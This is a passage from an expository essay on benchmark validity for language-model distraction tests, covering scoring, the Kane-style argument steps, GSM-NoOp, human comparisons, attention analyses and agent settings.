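When distracting sentences were added, Qwen 3-8B lost 14 points of accuracy, a smaller drop than the other models had, but its answers nearly doubled in length. A score based on accuracy alone leaves out that extra length. LLaMA 3 8B's answers were barely longer than before, and it lost about half its accuracy.

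Dividing tokens by accuracy gives tokens per correct answer, much as psychologists divide response time by the proportion correct. For Qwen 3-8B, this score rises from about 2,200 to 5,300. The score is convenient for estimating a bill, but a model that slows down and stays accurate can get the same score as one that answers quickly and gets more wrong, so a tester should report tokens and accuracy separately.

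Token counts are comparable only within a model. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 reasoning tokens per question and Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852, though their accuracies were a point apart, and companies count these tokens differently. Length limits can also affect scores. The reasoning models in *DAGGER* could write at most 7,168 tokens, and any answer that a distractor pushed past the limit would count as wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its length limit in 2.0% of its answers, which affected 14.7% of the question sets.

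### Which wrong answers?

None of these scores distinguishes a model that added Leo's pencils to Mira's from one that miscalculated 3 × 8. Testers can tell these errors apart by listing, before the test, the wrong answers that each distractor invites. For the Leo version, the list should include 17 (taking away 7 instead of 5) and 16 (putting 7 pencils in each box instead of 8), as well as 26 and 12. Testers should choose the numbers in the story so that ordinary slips rarely produce the same answers.

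Some will anyway, so the tester needs to count the same answers in the control. Here are invented results for a model that gets 90% right with neutral filler and 80% right with Leo:

| Answer | With neutral filler | With Leo's 7 pencils |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (correct) | 90% | 80% |
| 26, 12, 17 or 16 | 1% | 7% |
| Any other number | 8% | 12% |
| No answer | 1% | 1% |

Of the 10-point drop caused by the distractor, 6 points come from answers that use the 7. The other 4 come from mistakes in which the model left the 7 out of its sum, such as the $96 answer to the problem about Maria's soap. These still count as distraction, because filler of the same length didn't cause them.

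The distinction is useful with people too. The inattentive children whom Marzocchi and colleagues tested clearly made more procedural errors than other children, but the difference in calculation errors was much less clear. A single accuracy score would have obscured that contrast.

Sometimes the final answer doesn't show which mistake a model made. In GSM-DC, for example, so few answers are possible that many different errors lead to the same one. Yang and colleagues' scores for the written working help here, because a solution that passes on path accuracy but fails on step accuracy most likely contains a calculation error.

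Reasoning written in ordinary prose is harder for a program to check, so Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, though the researchers themselves only spot-checked the labels. They labelled no correct answers, so they couldn't tell whether models hedge more when they are wrong. A distraction study that labelled only failures would have the same gap. A model may mention Leo's pencils just as often when it correctly answers 19. If so, finding them in a wrong answer is no evidence that they caused the error.

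## What may be concluded from a distraction score?

A careful tester can report that adding Leo's pencils lowered a model's score by 10 points, and that 6 of those points were lost on answers that used the 7. People who cite such scores usually want to conclude more, for example that the model can't reason, or that nobody should trust it with untidy documents. Those conclusions need further evidence.

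### From answers to decisions

Cronbach and Meehl explain the difficulty with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation itself is not in dispute, but if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. The tester then collects more data and finds that X also correlates with how tense the students' friends think they are and how badly an electric shock disrupts their thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. Anxiety, but not ambition, explains this pattern.

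Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. The tester writes down every step that leads from the answers to the conclusion, along with the assumptions behind it, and then looks at the evidence for each. There are usually four steps. Here they are for the claim that GSM-NoOp, the benchmark with the smaller kiwis, shows that models match patterns instead of reasoning:

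| Step | Claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | o1-mini was wrong to answer 185 kiwis | 190 is the only defensible answer |
| Generalisation | o1-mini would lose about as much on other problems of this kind | the 100 templates are typical |
| Extrapolation | o1-mini matches patterns instead of reasoning | a solver that reasons would not make these mistakes |
| Decision | nobody should use o1-mini for work that needs reasoning | these mistakes predict mistakes at work, and something better is available |

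Good evidence for one step doesn't make up for poor evidence for another, and more ambitious claims need more evidence.

### Do models match patterns instead of reasoning?

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, which separates it from repeating a memorised solution. Besides the kiwi problem, they found that models' accuracy changed when the names in a problem were changed, changed more when the numbers were changed, and fell as necessary clauses were added. Neither the names nor the size of the kiwis would affect a program that applied the rules of arithmetic formally. They did affect the models, so it is fair to conclude that the models were not reasoning formally. The paper's conclusion, which is more cautious than some of its other passages, describes the models' reasoning as possibly "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

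Scoring has been the argument's biggest problem. In the 2026 re-test, models lost almost no accuracy on the added statements that its auditors judged clearly irrelevant. This objection doesn't apply to the kiwi problem, since a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, but GPT-4o's 32-point loss may not be a valid measure of distraction.

The evidence for generalisation is better. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when the researchers added two related but unneeded details. *DAGGER* found large losses on other Bangla problems. So models from 2024 and 2025 had trouble with related distractors outside the 100 templates, but it is harder to say how much, because these benchmarks use different kinds and numbers of distractors.

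The extrapolation to "pattern matching instead of reasoning" is the weakest step. It rests partly on the claim that accuracy varied too much between versions of the same problems. When only the names changed, Gemma2-9B averaged 88.6% over 50 sets of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who didn't test any children, write that nobody would expect such variation from a schoolchild with genuine mathematical understanding. But the scores of a child with an independent 88.6% chance of solving each question would vary more than that, with a standard deviation of √(0.886 × 0.114 ÷ 100), or 3.2 points.

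The effect of longer problems is more suggestive. Gemma2-9B fell from 84.4% on the shortest version of the problems to 79.1%, 68.1% and 41.8% as the researchers added clauses. If each clause added one step with the same small chance of a slip, accuracy would not fall faster with each one. However, the clauses weren't equally hard. In the paper's example about the price of a phone call, the last clause adds a 25% discount that applies only to bills over $10. GPT-4o lost only about 6 points between the shortest version and the longest.

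In its answer to the kiwi problem, o1-mini correctly doubled 44 and added three numbers, but in between it subtracted 5 for no good reason. Most of that working would count as reasoning under the paper's own definition. Two of the four models barely improved when shown eight worked examples of the same question, which is also awkward for the hypothesis, because it is hard to imagine better conditions for a solver that matches patterns.

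Much of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. If reasoning means following formal rules without being swayed by content, GSM-NoOp is good evidence that these models don't do it, but people don't do it either. More than a quarter of the adults in Lawson and colleagues' study got the price of a pack of chips wrong, and few readers would conclude that those adults can't reason. A claim that models lack something people have needs a comparison with people, which the GSM-NoOp paper doesn't make.

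Some decisions don't depend on whether a model reasons. A company that wants a model to mark children's homework can reject o1-mini for its 29-point loss, because the homework resembles the test. But the company does need to know how often homework contains statements like the one about small kiwis, which may be rare. GPT-4.1 found only 0.21 distractors per problem in the ordinary problems that *DAGGER* used for training, compared with 2.7 in its test variants.

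Testing experts disagree about whether the decision belongs in the argument. Messick thought that validity covers the social consequences of using a test as well as the meaning of its scores. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these concerns are incompatible and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. The homework example supports keeping them apart, since the company could have good reasons to reject o1-mini even if everyone had misunderstood what its score means.

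### How well do other benchmarks support their claims?

GSM-NoOp is not unusual. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords, a language model and then 29 expert reviewers to narrow these down to 445 benchmarks. Here is how many of the 445 provided various kinds of support, arranged by the step that each kind helps most:

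| Step | Kind of support | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Extrapolation | a definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Extrapolation | a comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Extrapolation | a comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Decision | a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Most papers define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. These proportions are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (average kappa of 0.52).

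Bean and colleagues recommend that designers say what a benchmark doesn't cover, measure the parts of a compound ability separately, and choose items that represent the whole range of the task. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model does with larger numbers. By the same reasoning, a score on a distraction benchmark that takes its base problems from GSM8K wouldn't predict how a model does with longer stories or larger numbers, because GSM8K's stories are short and its numbers small.

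Several recent papers apply Kane's approach to AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) asks designers to begin by stating the exact inference they want to draw from a score. Even a modest inference, such as that a model would have the same error rate on new questions of the same kind, rests on assumptions about how the benchmark's questions were chosen.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) deals with a problem that educational testers seldom face. A school examination usually has one organisation behind it, which can plan the whole argument, whereas evidence about AI comes from separate teams and somebody joins it together afterwards. For example, one team finds that GPT-4o subtracts small kiwis, another that a much smaller model attends to distracting words when it errs, and a third that weak pupils remember irrelevant details. Even if each finding is sound, together they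 don't show that GPT-4o subtracts the kiwis because it attends to them too much, as weak pupils do. Nobody has measured GPT-4o's attention on those problems, and nobody has given the pupils the kiwi problem.

People can also overstate a result as they repeat it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* (2026) points out that an argument may support one interpretation of a score without showing that the interpretation stays the same when the score appears elsewhere. "We hypothesize" in Mirzadeh and colleagues' abstract can easily become "Apple showed" in a slide or a headline.

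### Would people ignore the cats?

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short sentences to the end of mathematics problems, such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives." They report that such sentences made DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, three times as likely to answer wrongly. They also state that because the sentences have nothing to do with the problem, "humans ignore them when instructed to solve the problem", but they didn't test this. The researchers solved some of the altered problems themselves, but they already knew which words to ignore.

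The way the researchers found the sentences also makes the comparison with people unfair. A language model altered 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve, making up to 20 attempts on each to get a wrong answer from V3. It succeeded on 574, and R1 also got 114 of those altered problems wrong. The researchers then kept three sentences that worked on many different problems. If someone searched as hard for sentences that confuse people, they would surely find some, and people would look distractible when tested on those.

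The effect was also small. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 problems to about 10. A problem counted towards the 4.5% if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Even if the sentences were harmless, three attempts with a 1.5% chance of error each would produce at least one error on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of the problems. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 1.5% allows for this. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the paper lists them in the same order throughout, the 1.0 is for the cat sentence, which would mean that it had no effect on R1, although the abstract says that it more than doubles a model's chance of error.

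The sentence with the largest effect on R1 was "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" Unlike the idle remark about cats, it proposes an answer. In one geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens instead of 2,346 and failed to find a solution. It then settled on 175 because the problem had suggested it, as a stuck student might well do.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

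How much a distraction lowers people's scores depends a great deal on who they are and what they have to ignore. Undergraduates lost at most a point to irrelevant sketches and nail polish, Dutch pupils lost 3 or 4 points to an extra number, and adults online did far worse on the chips problem. There is therefore no single human score to compare models with.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and giving both the same tasks, instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Studies often fall short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes human baselines that rely on whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators. It also cites a review that found small samples, different questions for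 people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

The people a model is compared with don't always have to be representative adults. If a company wants to replace its bookkeepers with a model, the bookkeepers are the relevant population. But the report should say who the people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Distraction benchmarks could adopt this list unchanged.

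Practice and incentives are hard to match between people and models. A model that sees eight worked examples gets more practice than a person who sees one, and a person who earns a flat fee for finishing has a reason to hurry that the model lacks. A tester can give both the same examples and pay people for correct answers. If the prompt tells the model that some information may be irrelevant, people should be told this too.

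A study of sentence comprehension shows what a good comparison looks like and how hard it is to match everything. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, used garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. The question is then "Did the man hunt the deer?" These were the conditions:

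| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 456 sentence–question pairs, each shown to 10 people | the same sentences and questions |
| Practice | two practice items | several solved examples, none of them a garden-path sentence |
| Reading | one word every half second | the whole sentence at once |
| Time to answer | 5 seconds | no limit |
| Amount of testing | one question per person | eight prompts per question |

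People answered 37.0% of these questions correctly, but 95.4% when asked whether the deer ran into the woods. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. These scores don't show that o1-preview reads more carefully than people, because it could look at the whole sentence for as long as it needed.

The questions have a weakness also found in distraction benchmarks. The sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, so he may have hunted the deer. The researchers acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", but they counted "yes" as wrong. "No" is clearly right for sentences like "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", but only 48 of the 228 questions of this type were about such sentences.

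Giving each person one question was a good decision. Earlier studies gave people many garden-path sentences and found higher accuracy, and Amouyal and colleagues suspect that those participants learned what to look for. But this design needs thousands of participants. Even with 4,560 people, each question had only 10 answers, so an accuracy of 50% on one question has a margin of error of about 31 points either way. The data are enough to compare types of sentence but not to rank individual questions by difficulty.

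Re-examining a comparison can change its result. Rakshit, Hu and Mahowald revisited a claim that language models are worse than people at understanding very simple statements. They argue that the original study overestimated the people and underestimated the models, and that both had trouble with the same questions, those where a reader could reasonably infer more than the text states.

### Does an equal drop mean an equal cause?

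Suppose a fair comparison finds that people and a model both score 10 points lower when a problem mentions Leo's pencils. The reasons could still differ. People might forget who owned the 7 pencils, while the model might add any number whose unit matches the question.

*CogBattery* (2026), which gave models text versions of standard psychological tasks, contains a close match of this sort. In one task, people study a list of related words and later tend to "recognise" a related word that wasn't on it. A warning about this reduced such mistakes by 4.8 points in people and 5.3 points in models. But without the warning, people made the mistake 76.5% of the time and models 45.1%, and the models could still see the list. In another task, models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, against 7.2 for people, and didn't improve with practice. Looking words up in a prompt is a different process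 from remembering them, even though the warning helped models and people by a similar amount.

On the Stroop task of naming ink colours, conflicting words lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% in people and from 92.6% to 55.5% in models. In models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was about 9 points larger than in people. People do this task under time pressure, which the text version removes, so even equal scores wouldn't mean that people and models had done the same thing.

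If people and models respond in the same way when the suspected cause of a difficulty is changed, that is better evidence that they share the difficulty than similar average scores would be. Amouyal and colleagues wrote sentences to test three explanations for why garden-path sentences are hard. For example, if people misread "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" partly because men do hunt deer, they should do better when "deer" is replaced with "child", and they did. Many models improved too, and within a family of models the stronger ones tended to resemble people more. These results don't show that the mechanism is the same, since the models never had to read the sentence one word at a time.

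Gupta and colleagues, who mixed word problems together to overload small models, have prepared for a similar comparison by predicting how people will do under each condition. For example, they expect people to make more mistakes when the extra problems resemble the target. They left the human experiment for later and say it should not assume that people and models share a mechanism.

### Looking inside the model

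Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which should make it easier to identify a cause. *Lost in the Noise* analyzed attention in a small reasoning model and found that wrong answers went along with heavy attention to the distracting words. The researchers conclude that the model often relies on misleading signals.

That may be right, but a correlation can't show whether the attention caused the mistakes, resulted from them, or shared a cause with them. Some distracting sentences may be easier to mistake for part of the question, which could draw more attention to them and produce more errors, even if the extra attention itself did no harm. The researchers add that a model may sometimes attend to a distractor to dismiss it.

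To find out whether attention causes errors, researchers have to change it. *Back to the Question* (2026) did this in models that answer questions about images, blocking only the connections through which later parts of the text could draw on the distracting images. Some wrong answers became right, so information from the distractors was contributing to those errors. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the researchers had to tell the program which images were distractors, so the model did not have to judge relevance itself. The experiment shows how the irrelevant information got into the answer, but not why the model failed to leave it out. The result may not hold for arithmetic in text, though the same method would work there.

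### Loading a model as people are loaded

Psychologists often study limited working memory by having people do two tasks at once. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried this with language models by putting sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". The models then answered a question about the sentence. Some sentences were plausible (a bartender blends a cocktail) and others weren't (a cocktail blends a bartender). People doing a second task tend to rely on plausibility, so they do worse on the implausible sentences.

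There were three conditions: the sentence alone, the sentence with sums that the model was told to ignore, and the sentence with sums that it had to solve. The second condition lets us separate the harm done by irrelevant text from the harm done by extra work, which most distraction benchmarks can't do.

With GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences tended to be widest when the model had to solve the sums. GPT-4.1 and three open models generally did about as badly when they only had to ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the presence of the sums was enough to hurt their performance.

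The human evidence is limited. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people with university degrees, but only 14 met the accuracy requirements that were also applied to the models. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 points with the sentence alone, 3.5 points with sums to ignore and 6.4 points with sums to solve. This order fits the theory, but 14 people answering 65 questions each provide only about 150 answers for each kind of sentence in each condition, so the increase from 2.5 to 6.4 points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The researchers didn't run a statistical test because they had so little data.

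The sums also probably do not load a model the way they load a person. A person has to keep the beginning of the sentence in mind while adding 2 and 3, but a model can refer back to the whole text at any time, and a reasoning model can copy out the sentence without the sums before it answers. The sums clearly made the task harder for some models, but the experiment did not measure "limited working memory", which is a description borrowed from people.

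A tester could still use this design to study distraction by asking solvers to do the pencil problem with and without a second task, and with and without Leo's 7 pencils. If the second task makes Leo's pencils reduce people's accuracy more, but doesn't do the same to a model's, then people and the model probably add the 7 because of different causes.

### Long documents, tools and agents

The largest extrapolation is from school arithmetic to the work that people now give to models. Arithmetic word problems are short, everyone can agree on the answer, and a tester can change one word and leave everything else alone. This makes them useful for checking, for example, whether a model confuses one owner's things with another's.

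Distraction scores are much worse for predicting how often a model will make mistakes elsewhere. In *Lost in the Noise*, related but unhelpful text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than 5 points on a mathematics contest and by about 50 points on a set of customer-service tasks that require tools. Across the seven models in that study, the losses on those two tests had a correlation of −0.34. Seven models are far too few to show that the relationship is negative, and one of them could hardly do the customer-service tasks even without the added text, but these results give no reason to use one loss to predict the other.

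In a long document, a model must also find the facts it needs, which a three-sentence story doesn't test. The tests with shuffled sentences showed that a model can solve the target problem when extra problems are placed next to it and still fail when the same sentences are mixed together. A model that uses tools must also judge whether to trust what they return. The pencil problem contains no false statements, so it can't show whether a model will accept a false search result.

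Agents work in many steps, and a mistake in one step can affect the next. *Lost in the Noise* found that models given tools such as a retriever and a calculator did better than models without them on clean inputs, but worse on inputs with any of the three kinds of noise. The paper suggests that the agents trusted whatever the tools returned, built early mistakes into later plans, and kept calling tools that added more irrelevant material. A model that wrongly uses an irrelevant detail in 1% of steps, and never recovers, would lose about 1 point on a one-step school test but fail about 18% of tasks with 20 steps (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the true failure rate could be much lower, but a school test can't measure how often they do.

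Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so there is seldom a realistic task to check a simple test against. A designer could build the check into the benchmark by putting the same distractor into several settings. In a story, Leo has 7 pencils and the question is about Mira's. In a long document, Leo's order is one of 200 in a shop's records, and the question is about Mira's order. In a tool task, the agent queries a database for Mira's stock and gets Leo's as well, correctly labelled. All three versions have the same needed facts and the same irrelevant one, and each would have its own control that leaves Leo out.

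If the models that lose the most accuracy on the story also lose the most on the records and the database, and their accuracy without distractions doesn't explain the pattern, then the story test is a reasonable guide to the other two and is easier to run. If the same models don't lose the most on all three, designers interested in agents will have to test them directly.
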